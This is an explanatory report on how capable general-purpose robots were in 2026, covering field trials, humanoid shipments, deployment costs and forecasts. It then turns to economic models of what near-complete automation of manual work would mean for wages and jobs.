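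Learned control can greatly reduce the work of giving a robot a new task. BusinessGhana reports that in an early experiment with an air fryer, Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts. After researchers spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, it succeeded in 95 per cent. But π0.7 cannot turn a broad request into a plan. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, says it cannot make toast unless a person describes the steps.

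Robot makers can now adapt such models instead of building their own. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other firms (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A firm uploads recordings from its robots and receives a version of the model adjusted to those robots.

### Reliable at practised tasks, unreliable in new places

In September 2026 Figure tested robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. Robots running the same model trained without a dataset of human behaviour completed the task in 9 per cent.

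Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials in homes it had never seen, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. It matched the success rate of Figure's previous model, which had needed recordings from the place where it would work, and it used half as much task-specific data.

The robots were slow, however. One took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to the Chinese site 智东西 (*Figure新模型来了*, 2026). That is over 75 seconds per towel, while most people can fold one in a few seconds. The site also describes a robot that missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. The robots that Frey and Osborne described in 2013 often could not recover in this way.

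Robots do much better at tasks they have practised. GEN-1, a model Generalist AI introduced in April 2026, averaged a 99 per cent success rate across six tasks, according to The Robot Report. Its predecessor averaged 64 per cent, and models trained from scratch averaged 19 per cent. Without help, robots running GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, packed blocks more than 1,800 times and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. They assembled a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for the previous model, according to RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026). Success rates on some complex tasks fell short of 99 per cent, especially at a useful speed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

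In a longer factory trial in China, a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time for a step in making seat belts from 18 seconds to 12.9, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Six practised tasks | 99% |
| VLAct | Short practised tasks with one arm | 92.5% |
| VLAct | Longer tasks with unfamiliar objects or extra steps | 82.5% |
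| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts with arms for which no folding data existed | 80% |
| Helix 2.5 | Household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

The tasks differ, so the table is only a rough comparison. VLAct is a research model that *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested with ten trials per task, so one failure changes a task's score by ten percentage points. Even so, it has a large lead on unfamiliar objects over a similar model without the extra training, which scored 47.5 per cent. π0.7 scored 80 per cent, the same as experienced human operators steering the same arms by remote control for the first time, which suggests that the arms were part of the difficulty.

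An employer in 2026 could therefore have a robot that did one task reliably in one place, or a robot that attempted many tasks in many places and often failed. Neither could easily replace a worker whose duties change through the day. The company Generalist AI has begun to narrow the gap between the two with GEN-1.5, which can copy a task after one demonstration and no further training. IoT Tech News (2026) reports that its success rates are modest and the tasks are short and simple.

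### Hands, touch and rare errors

A humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on 22 August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to Human Resources Director's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* (2026). But Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that humanoids that run and do backflips still can't tie a shoelace or chop vegetables. Running mainly involves the robot's own body and the ground, which engineers can simulate well, whereas a shoelace is limp and changes shape with every movement of the fingers.

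Cameras also help robots least at the moment of contact. The robot's fingers hide part of the object, and an image does not show how hard they are pressing or whether a jar has begun to slip. People feel these things through their skin and adjust their grip without thinking. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids will not learn dexterity from video because video contains no record of touch. Robots' work with T-shirts and towels in 2026 shows that they can handle soft objects better than they used to, but a slightly clumsy grip does less damage to a shirt than to a glass or a patient's arm.

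Even a low error rate means frequent interruptions. A robot that takes 12.1 seconds a box and succeeds 99 per cent of the time would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail at three, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, that takes 48 minutes of their day. Errors also accumulate over a sequence of steps. If each step in a ten-step task succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only 82 per cent of the time, unless the robot can detect and correct its mistakes.

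Some firms already employ people to intervene remotely when robots need help. In a statement published by Physical Intelligence, one company that runs robots on its models lists "less fatigue for our remote intervention team" among the benefits of a newer version. Employing these workers adds to the cost of using the robots, but it also creates a small number of new jobs.

### Where the humanoids went

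Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that the market research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. That was more than five times the figure for a year earlier and more than the roughly 18,500 shipped in all of 2025. The International Federation of Robotics has a lower figure for 2025, 7,000, because it counts only full-size machines. AgiBot, the largest maker in 2025 by IDC's count, shipped about 5,200 humanoids that year, 1,300 of them full-size, according to CGTN (2026).

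In the first half of 2026, 69 per cent of humanoid robot shipments went to research and education, shows and displays, and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these IDC figures in *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台* (2026). At the data-collection centres, people use the robots to produce training recordings.

Sellers describes the other 31 per cent, about 7,700 robots, as going into real-world work, but this share also includes small humanoids that households bought to teach children or keep someone company. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says humanoids in factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Even if all 7,700 worked one full shift a day at that rate, they would do the work of fewer than 4,000 people worldwide.

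Other counts differ widely. TechNode (2026) reports global shipments of 19,100 humanoids for the same half-year, with over 70 per cent going to industrial and commercial uses. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report that puts shipments from China alone at twice that number. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap.

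The disagreement about use matters more for jobs, because a robot delivered to a factory may not be doing production work there. According to IDC, industrial humanoids in 2025 were mainly on demonstration lines and in trials to prove that they could work at all. Nexithon Technologies reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working.

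Learned control is also spreading on ordinary robot arms, which a count of humanoids leaves out. IDC valued the 2025 market for industrial robots with learned-control software at about 3.6 billion yuan, compared with 2.1 billion for humanoids and similar new machines in industry. The arms load machines, polish parts and check quality. The International Federation of Robotics includes them in its statistics on industrial robots but does not separate them from arms that follow a fixed program.

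### Digit in the warehouse and Figure 02 at BMW

Agility Robotics' Digit has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid robot. It moves plastic boxes called totes from wheeled robots to conveyors at a GXO logistics warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Agility's *The Latest From Agility* reports that GXO signed a multi-year contract in June 2024 and that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025.

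The 100,000 totes average about 270 per working day between those dates. A person who lifted one every 20 seconds would move 270 in an hour and a half. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility's investor slides list three robots at the site, but it is unclear how many were there at once. Neither Agility nor its customers publish the number of totes each robot moves per hour or the share that needed a person's help, so outsiders cannot calculate how much labour the robots saved.

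Digit also moved about 25,000 totes at the factories of Schaeffler, a German car-parts maker, with roughly 98 per cent accuracy. Sellers takes these figures, which imply about 500 errors, from Agility's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but Nexithon Technologies attributes the 98 per cent to the GXO warehouse. The robots work in protected areas away from people because a heavy machine that balances on two legs can fall on someone. Agility is designing its next model, Digit 5, to work closer to staff.

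Agility Robotics had only $1.8 million in sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. In the first half of 2026, it had $174,362 in revenue and sold no robots, Nexithon Technologies reports.

Agility also has an order for 1,000 robots worth more than $300 million, but the customer is a related party, and the deal depends on the robots meeting agreed milestones. GXO's experience is better evidence, because it has used the robots. Its chief executive said the company had not yet earned a return on humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. GXO still plans to put Digit in two more warehouses in early 2027. It has also signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, so it evidently thinks the robots will improve enough to pay for themselves.

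Figure's earlier model, Figure 02, spent 11 months in BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped build over 30,000 cars, about three parts per car. Figure then retired them. BMW is now testing a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics in Leipzig and describes such robots as a supplement to its existing automation.

At each of these sites, employers used robots built for many tasks to do one repetitive task in one controlled area. This puts the robots in competition with conveyors and fixed arms as well as with people.

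### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's price says little about the cost of its work. The following example is illustrative. It uses the average price of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, about $29,600, and assumes that the robot runs for 12,000 hours before it wears out. The machine then costs $2.47 for each hour it runs. Suppose that it also needs $8 an hour of supervision, which is what each robot's share would be if one person costing $32 an hour looked after four of them. If it works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one:

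cost per human-equivalent hour = (price / working life in hours + supervision per hour) / speed relative to a person

= ($2.47 + $8.00) / 0.5 = about $21

At Amazon's robotic warehouse in Shreveport, ordinary hourly workers start at $19.50, and payroll taxes and benefits add to that cost, so the robot in the example would roughly break even. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

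| Assumption | Twice as favourable | Half as favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Working life: 24,000 or 6,000 hours | $18.47 | $25.87 |
| Supervision: $4 or $16 an hour | $12.93 | $36.93 |
| Speed: equal to a person's, or a quarter of it | $10.47 | $41.87 |

Speed matters most, because a slow robot needs more hours of both machine and supervisor time for the same work. Supervision makes up three-quarters of the hourly cost, so it matters almost as much, while the robot's working life matters least and a cheaper robot would help little. An hour of human-equivalent work would still cost $16 if the robot were free, but about $9 if one person could supervise sixteen robots instead of four.

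The example understates the robot's cost because it leaves out maintenance, software, electricity and installation, and because the average price includes many small models, made for schools and shows, that could not lift a tote. Crowe reports Agility's planned prices for Digit 5, which are closer to what a warehouse would pay. Renting one would cost about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 setup fee, with software and maintenance included, or about $535,000 over its five-year life.

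If Digit 5 ran for two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year, the rent alone would be $26.75 an hour. If supervision added $8 an hour and the robot worked at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost almost $70. Agility is aiming for more than 20 productive hours a day. At 20 hours every day of the year, the rent would fall to about $15 an hour, which would undercut warehouse pay only if the robot also worked at nearly human speed with little supervision. Employers pay Agility about $500,000 to test Digit in their own operations.

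### Forecasts and their record

| Source | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | April 2026 | More than 510,000 humanoids shipped a year by 2030 |
| IDC | September 2026 | More than 750,000 a year by 2030 |
| Gartner | January 2026 | Fewer than 20 companies using humanoids in production in factories or supply chains through 2028 |
| Tesla | October 2026 | 20,000 Optimus robots a week, after at least a year |
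| Agility | 2026 | Around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030 |

IDC published its earlier forecast in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) and raised it by about half within five months. The new figure is close to the 806,000 industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install in 2029. Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week would amount to over a million a year, more than IDC forecasts for the whole world in 2030.

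Gartner, another research firm, sounds far more cautious than IDC, but both forecasts could prove right because Gartner counts companies rather than robots. A few companies could buy thousands of robots each, while schools, shows and households buy many of the rest. Legs give an employer no advantage on a flat floor, and Gartner expects wheeled robots built for a particular purpose to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

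Recent forecasts of humanoid shipments have been too low. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected China's market to reach 14,000 humanoids, then doubled that figure and later raised it again, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). IDC counted over 19,000 shipped by China in the first six months of the year.

Forecasts of when robots would do useful work have been too early. In July 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected the company to have useful humanoid robots in its own factories in 2025 and hoped to make them in large numbers for other firms in 2026. Tesla did not start a production line in Fremont, California, until the last quarter of 2026, and Musk now expects sales to other companies to begin around the end of 2027.

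In *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), IDC doubts that American robot makers will reach mass production before the end of 2028. They depend on China for motors, batteries and rare-earth materials. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made mobile robots, though models already certified can stay on sale. If the rule lasts until 2030, IDC expects the American humanoid market that year to be 58 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. American workers could therefore face competition from humanoids later than Chinese workers, for reasons unrelated to the robots' abilities.

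Brooks's forecasts are unusually easy to check because he attached dates to them in January 2018 and scores them every New Year. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that before 2026 not even a laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home. Figure's test in 30 homes took place in 2026, the first year he had allowed, but it tested chores, and the forecast also covered steps and narrow passages. His prediction about hands has held so far but cannot be confirmed until 2030.

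Many roboticists share his caution. At a robotics conference in China, some 3,000 people attended a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80 per cent voted no beforehand and 90 per cent afterwards. Goldberg attributes the shift to a speaker who pointed out that American unemployment had stayed roughly constant through a century of inventions. Because that argument is about the economy, the first vote is better evidence about the technology.

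Optimists answer that robots now improve with more data, unlike older ones. Generalist AI found that as it scaled up training, performance improved together on every unpractised task it tracked. Figure found a similarly predictable gain from recordings of human behaviour. On this view, improving robots' hands and reliability requires more recordings and larger models, but no new idea. Arnaud Robert, the president of Hexagon Robotics, thinks the industry's question is now how quickly humanoids can become productive and versatile.

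Failure rates show how far the optimists' trend still has to go. With Figure's dataset, failures in unfamiliar homes fell by roughly half, from 91 in every 100 trials to 44. Reaching 99 per cent success would take more than five further halvings. Generalist AI achieved a reduction almost that large in a single generation, from 36 failures in 100 to one, but on tasks its robots had practised.

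## What economic theory says if robots can do nearly all manual work

Suppose engineers eliminate those failures and robots can do nearly all manual work reliably. No economy has been in that position, so there are no data on how wages would change. Economists have to rely on models, whose results range from wages that rise forever to wages too low to live on. Much of the difference comes from whether the models assume that some work will always remain that machines cannot do, and how cheap they assume the machines will become.

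### A line of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, treat the economy as a line of tasks running from N − 1 to N, ordered by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines can do every task below a threshold, I, and people do the tasks between I and N. Automation raises I, while new tasks raise N. Because the line's length stays at 1, each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom.

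In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so the labour share equals the length of line that people still cover:

labour share = N − I

wage = (N − I) × output per worker

Moving the threshold up shortens the human part of the line, which is the displacement effect. It also raises output per worker, which is the productivity effect. If machines take over a small extra slice of the line, ΔI, while the total stock of machines and the number of workers stay the same, then roughly

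change in wage = ln(worker's cost / machine's cost) × ΔI − ΔI / (N − I)

Both costs are for the same task, and ln is the natural logarithm, which is zero when the costs are equal. The table shows what happens when people start with 60 per cent of the line and machines take over one more percentage point.

| Machine's cost, as a share of the worker's | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Change in wage | Change in wage after new investment |
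|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.05% | −1.7% | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| 20% | +1.6% | −1.7% | −0.1% | +2.7% |
| 10% | +2.3% | −1.7% | +0.6% | +3.8% |

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces does the most harm to wages, because it saves the economy almost nothing. If labour's share of income is 60 per cent, wages rise only when the worker costs more than five times as much as the machine.

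The results after new investment are better because automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them. If they keep building until the return on machines falls to its old level, wages end up higher in every row. But this version of the model has only one kind of worker, who can move to any task left to people. A bricklayer who cannot become an electrician may be worse off even when the average wage rises.

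### Whether new tasks have kept pace

If new tasks for workers appear as fast as existing tasks are automated, the labour share stays constant and wages grow with output. Acemoglu and Restrepo give a reason to expect some balance between the two. Automation raises productivity more than wages, which makes it more profitable to invent tasks that use labour. They add that this incentive is not guaranteed to be strong enough to keep pace with automation.

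*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures new tasks by comparing successive editions of the index that US census staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. The index lists about 30,000 job titles, and the Census Bureau adds a title when enough people report work that no existing one covers. The bureau added wind turbine technicians in 2010 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018. The paper estimates that roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had a job title added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work.

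These percentages are approximate because the census does not record how many people hold each title. If 46 per cent of an occupation's titles were new, Autor and colleagues assumed that 46 per cent of its workers held them. Some new titles also describe old work that had become common enough to list, such as "sommelier", added in 2010. The index cannot show how many tasks disappeared, because the bureau does not systematically remove obsolete titles. The 60 per cent figure is good evidence that new work has been plentiful, but it doesn't show whether it made up for the work that machines took over.

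Patents provide a better test of that. Autor and colleagues used software to compare the text of US patents with job titles, which describe what an occupation produces, and with lists of the tasks its workers do. They counted a patent for strengthening fingernails as augmenting the work of nail technicians because it resembles their job title. A patent for an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the tasks of mail handlers, so they counted it as automating that work. Occupations with more augmenting patents gained new titles and jobs, while those with more automating patents lost jobs and gained no extra titles.

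The job losses associated with automating patents appear to have grown since 1980, while the gains from augmenting patents have not. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough for a definitive conclusion, but the best available evidence is that new technology has become less favorable to workers.

Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paying factory and office jobs. Since then, new work for people without a college education has been mainly in low-paid personal and health services. Many of those jobs depend on dexterity and on moving around cluttered places, so they are among the jobs that capable general-purpose robots would threaten next.

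Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that only one of five kinds of technological change, the creation of new tasks, is sure to make human expertise more valuable. In the 2018 model, people always have the advantage in a new task, but a robot that learns from demonstrations might learn the task as soon as people do.

### The ceiling on wages

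Suppose robots can do a job for $c per human-equivalent hour, and firms can build as many as anyone wants to rent at that price. No employer will pay a person more than $c for the same work. The wage can fall further than its buying power, because cheaper robots also make some goods cheaper. In the next table, a worker starts on $20 an hour. Half covers goods whose prices fall with c once c drops below $20, and half covers things like housing whose prices do not change.

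| Robot cost, c | Highest wage | Cost of what $20 used to buy | Buying power of an hour's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 | $20.00 | 100% |
| $10 | $10 | $15.00 | 67% |
| $5 | $5 | $12.50 | 40% |
| $2 | $2 | $11.00 | 18% |

If every price fell as fast as c, the worker would lose nothing. The loss therefore depends on the share of people's spending that goes to things robots do not make cheaper.

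The wage ceiling applies to a particular job, so a packer whose job now pays $5 an hour can leave for one that robots cannot do, if there is one. The ceiling also depends on robots being plentiful. If factories can make only a few, the owner of a robot that costs $5 an hour to run can charge almost $20 an hour for it, and wages fall only as more robots arrive.

Comparative advantage determines which job a person does, but the rental price of robots still sets a ceiling on the pay. Comparative advantage likewise did not guarantee that a horse's work would cover the cost of its upkeep. Suppose that in an hour a robot can pack 100 boxes or clean 10 rooms, while a person can pack 20 boxes or clean 5 rooms. The person is worse at both but relatively better at cleaning. If a robot rents for $6 an hour, it cleans a room for 60 cents, so a person who cleans five rooms in an hour earns $3. If robots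 are so scarce that one rents for $60 an hour, the same person earns $30.

### Lower wages, a lower labour share and unemployment

The labour share can fall without wages falling, and wages can fall without causing unemployment. The following examples all start from an economy with 60 workers.

| Case | Output | Labour share | People in work | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 | 1.00 |
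| Lower labour share, higher wages | 1,000 | 10% | 60 | 1.67 |
| Lower labour share, lower wages | 150 | 20% | 60 | 0.50 |
| Lower labour share, job losses | 120 | 40% | 48 | 1.00 |

Like the model that Mishel and Bivens criticised, most formal models of automation do not include unemployment. In practice, a legal minimum wage can stop pay from falling far enough to keep everyone in work, and people may stop looking for work when pay falls below what they can get from benefits or relatives. Where a model predicts a fall in wages, real statistics could therefore show a fall in the employment-to-population ratio.

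Living standards also don't depend on wages alone, since people can have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse while most people become much better off. Their company sells automation, which is a reason for caution about the prediction that most people will be better off. A collapse in wages is a common result in models where machines can do everything.

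### Korinek and Suh: does the range of human tasks have an end?

In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it did so because human labour was what limited output. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens when labour no longer limits output. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means machines that can do every task people can.

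Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground ranks high, although people find it easy. Computing is an incomplete measure of how hard manual work is for robots, which also lack a good sense of touch, but the model only requires that tasks have some order of difficulty. They also break work into pieces so small that a new job is just a new combination of old pieces. Under this assumption, new jobs don't protect workers once machines can do all the pieces.

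The main model has identical workers, competitive markets and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as

machines / workers > share of tasks machines can do / share they cannot do

With ten units of machinery per worker, people lose this advantage when machines can do 10/11 (about 91 per cent) of tasks. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent as workers all move into the few remaining tasks. So wages can collapse even while some work still requires people.

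| Scenario | Tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No end; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but an endless supply remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

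Even if some tasks always remain for humans, wages can fall unless investment keeps up with automation, because extra machinery makes labour scarce again. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse in the long run if the rate exceeds 18 per cent. In an extension where machines also speed up invention, wages can grow again even after a collapse.

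The size of the collapse in wages is not well established. The economist Philip Trammell points out that a modeller who makes machines perfect substitutes for people has to choose which other features of the economy to hold constant, and that different choices lead to very different final wages. Trammell says Korinek confirmed to him that nothing in particular justifies the paper's choice.

### Restrepo: higher wages and a vanishing labour share

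Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that machines can do every kind of work, but reaches a less gloomy result. In his model, each task requires a finite amount of computing, or of computing and energy combined if the work is physical. These resources grow without limit, markets are competitive, and doubling all inputs doubles output.

Restrepo uses the term "bottleneck work" for work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. If only people did this work, its price would rise until automating it became profitable, so machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. The economy could keep growing without an increase in other work, such as crafts and hospitality. People alone may continue to do some of this other work, because it pays too little to justify using machines.

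A person doing work that machines also do earns the value of the machine resources saved. Suppose that replacing an hour of a plumber's time takes resources that could otherwise make $40 worth of goods. The plumber earns $40, and still does when the economy has a hundred times more machines, because each unit of machine resources goes on producing the same amount. The labour share meanwhile shrinks:

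labour share = H / (Q + H)

Here H is the machine resources needed to replace all human work, and Q is the machine resources in use. The formula is exact if machines do some of every kind of work, and gives an upper limit otherwise. Workers receive half of all income when Q equals H and 1 per cent when Q is 99 times H, but their wage is the same in both cases.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. The argument is strong within its assumptions, but they are restrictive. It holds only if human skill and computing are the only scarce inputs, because people in the zone would otherwise have to outbid machine owners for land and energy. His starting economy also has no computing resources, whereas today's workers rely on equipment that its owners could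 move to more profitable uses. Even if total wages rose, many workers could still earn less.

The wage in Restrepo's model is stable only once machines have stopped getting better at using their resources. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so at least the computing a robot needs is far from that point. That estimate does not cover the cost of robot bodies.

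How quickly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. They adjust gradually if machine resources are scarce, but can drop suddenly if the machines already exist and lack only the software. This could happen if a large fleet of general-purpose robots received an update that let them do a new task.

Trammell offers an explanation of why the models disagree. Adding robots that can do everything is like adding people, and a country that doubles both its population and its equipment does not become poorer per head. The effect on wages depends on how much capital a robot takes compared with the equipment that makes workers productive. Suppose each worker now uses $200,000 of equipment, and equipment earns a third of income. By Trammell's formula, if a robot that can replace a worker takes $100,000 of capital, wages settle 37 per cent below today's level. If it takes $800,000, investors give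 workers more equipment before they build any robots, and wages settle 26 per cent above today's level. The break-even point is $400,000. Today's humanoids cost far less than that, but they can do only a small part of a person's work.

### Scarce land, energy and materials

Shortages of motors or rare-earth metals would limit the number of robots and keep their rental price high, which would protect wages while the shortages lasted. Shortages of things that investment can never expand, such as land, have the opposite effect because people need them too. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, describes land becoming so valuable for powering and housing machines that a person's wage no longer buys enough food.

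The size of this effect depends on the share of income that goes to the scarce resource. Suppose that share is 10 per cent, and robots and new equipment make the combined supply of labour and capital ten times larger. In a standard model, output rises only about eightfold and the wage falls by 21 per cent. Ordinary productivity growth of 2 per cent a year would make up the loss in about 12 years. If the supply grew a thousandfold instead, the wage would halve.

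When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource with the same 10 per cent share to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising forever. But they leave out other productivity growth, which could postpone the peak. Barnett argues that such growth must eventually end, since 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. That argument is little help in predicting wages this century. His guess, which doesn't come from a model, is that there is a one-in-three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

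### Customers who want a person

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages can continue to grow. But the preference for people may not last. Keeping human judges would be hard to justify if machines proved fairer. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch.

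*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, raises a similar possibility, that a "relational sector" would stay scarce. This sector might include some manual work, such as care, hairdressing and waiting at tables, but it would not include packing boxes, because customers never meet the packer.

How much this work could pay depends on how much income robots generate for everyone else. If people spent a tenth of total income on human service and there were no other jobs, workers in the earlier table would earn more than their starting pay at an output of 1,000, but only a quarter of it at an output of 150.

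### The tasks that robots cannot do

If robots can do nearly all manual work, the work that still needs people becomes more valuable. Robots that lay bricks and fit roofs would let builders put up more houses, which would raise electricians' pay if only people could do the wiring. Bricklayers would gain from this only if they could become electricians. When Korinek and Suh allow for unequal skills, they find that a shrinking group of workers may earn ever more while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

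Suppose 100 manual workers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, and robots take over 95 of the tasks. The other five tasks employed only five people, so their output would have to grow 20-fold to employ all 100. High pay for those tasks would also give robot makers a strong reason to automate them next. Restrepo finds that a group's wage drops suddenly when machines that are already plentiful become able to do its last task.

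### Office workers looking for manual jobs

Software could reduce manual wages before robots do, by pushing office workers into manual jobs. Korinek and Suh's bout-of-automation scenario covers the case where AI quickly takes over office work and harder tasks remain. Suppose that 40 of every 100 workers have manual jobs and 60 have office jobs. If software displaces half of the office workers and they all find manual work, the number of manual workers rises from 40 to 70. If employers spend the same total on manual labour as before, the average manual wage falls by 43 per cent. Spending on manual labour would have to rise by 75 per cent to keep that wage constant. Cheaper office work would leave customers with more money for building, repairs and care, but probably not enough to raise spending that much within a few years.

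Lower wages would in turn delay the adoption of robots. A robot that costs $15 an hour is worth renting in place of a packer who earns $20, but not once competition from former office workers has pushed the packer's pay down to $11.40.

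## What small effects so far can and cannot say about later ones

Manual employment in the United States showed no sharp fall in late 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *November Jobs Report* that manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, about 0.1 per cent of the factory workforce, although total payrolls fell by 6,000. Transport and warehousing gained jobs in October, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). These totals cannot isolate the effect of robots, but they rule out a large and sudden loss of jobs.

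One would expect small effects so far whether robots do little harm in general or harmful robots are possible but barely in use yet.

### Recoveries, slow adoption and ageing

Total employment has recovered from every earlier wave of machines. Andra Keay gave the car as an example at the robotics debate in China. According to Nautilus, people expected the car to ruin blacksmiths, buggy drivers and horse trainers, but it also created work in car factories, road building, the petrol trade and motels.

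Adoption of new technology has usually been slow. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 about AI and robots in the American economy. The economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as a reason very capable machines might raise growth only modestly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity.

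Manufacturing also limits how quickly robots can displace workers. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software. IDC expects makers to ship about 750,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030. Even if all of them went to American employers and each did one person's job, replacing the country's roughly 7 million labourers and movers at that rate would take more than nine years.

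An ageing population helps workers in two ways. Robots can take over the work of people who retire without anyone being dismissed, and older people need care, which creates jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that services for elderly and disabled people will add 625,400 jobs between 2025 and 2035, more than any other detailed industry. But the need for care protects workers only while robots are bad at providing it. If robots could do that work too, an ageing population would increase the demand for robots.

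### Workers who had somewhere to go

Past industrial robots did a narrow set of tasks, such as welding, painting and moving parts. A welder who lost a job to one could still drive a lorry, stock shelves or look after the elderly, because no robot could do those things. Nearly all the evidence on robots therefore comes from workers who had other work to move into, even if it paid less. The forecast describes robots that can do the next job too, and the evidence includes few such cases.

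Britain's hand spinners may be the closest historical case, since many parishes still had little or no work for women about sixty years after spinning machines began to spread.

Harm could also arrive late and then quickly, because an employer has no reason to buy a robot until it costs less than the worker. Suppose a robot costs $40 today to do the work a person does in an hour, and that cost falls by 15 per cent a year. Employers pay workers between $18 and $22 an hour for the same work. No employer gains by switching for more than three and a half years. Then the robot's cost falls below $22, and 15 months later it is below $18, so every employer has a reason to buy. A researcher who studied only the first three years would find no effect and could easily conclude, wrongly, that none would follow.

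In practice the change would take longer than 15 months, because factories could not build the robots that fast. That limit would matter less for a second wave. If employers had already bought general-purpose robots for one job, a software update might let the same machines do another.

### Why ten times the robots need not mean ten times the loss

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points. This estimate can be scaled up to a 2-point drop for ten more robots per thousand workers only if the new robots do the same tasks in the same industries and customers respond to lower prices as they did before.

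The estimated net loss is the number of jobs that robots eliminate minus the number that appear elsewhere, so a modest change in either number can change the estimate a great deal. The table uses invented numbers.

| New robots compared with past ones | Jobs eliminated per robot | Jobs created for people per robot | Net change from 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No different | 4 | 3 | −10 |
| Half as productive | 2 | 1.5 | −5 |
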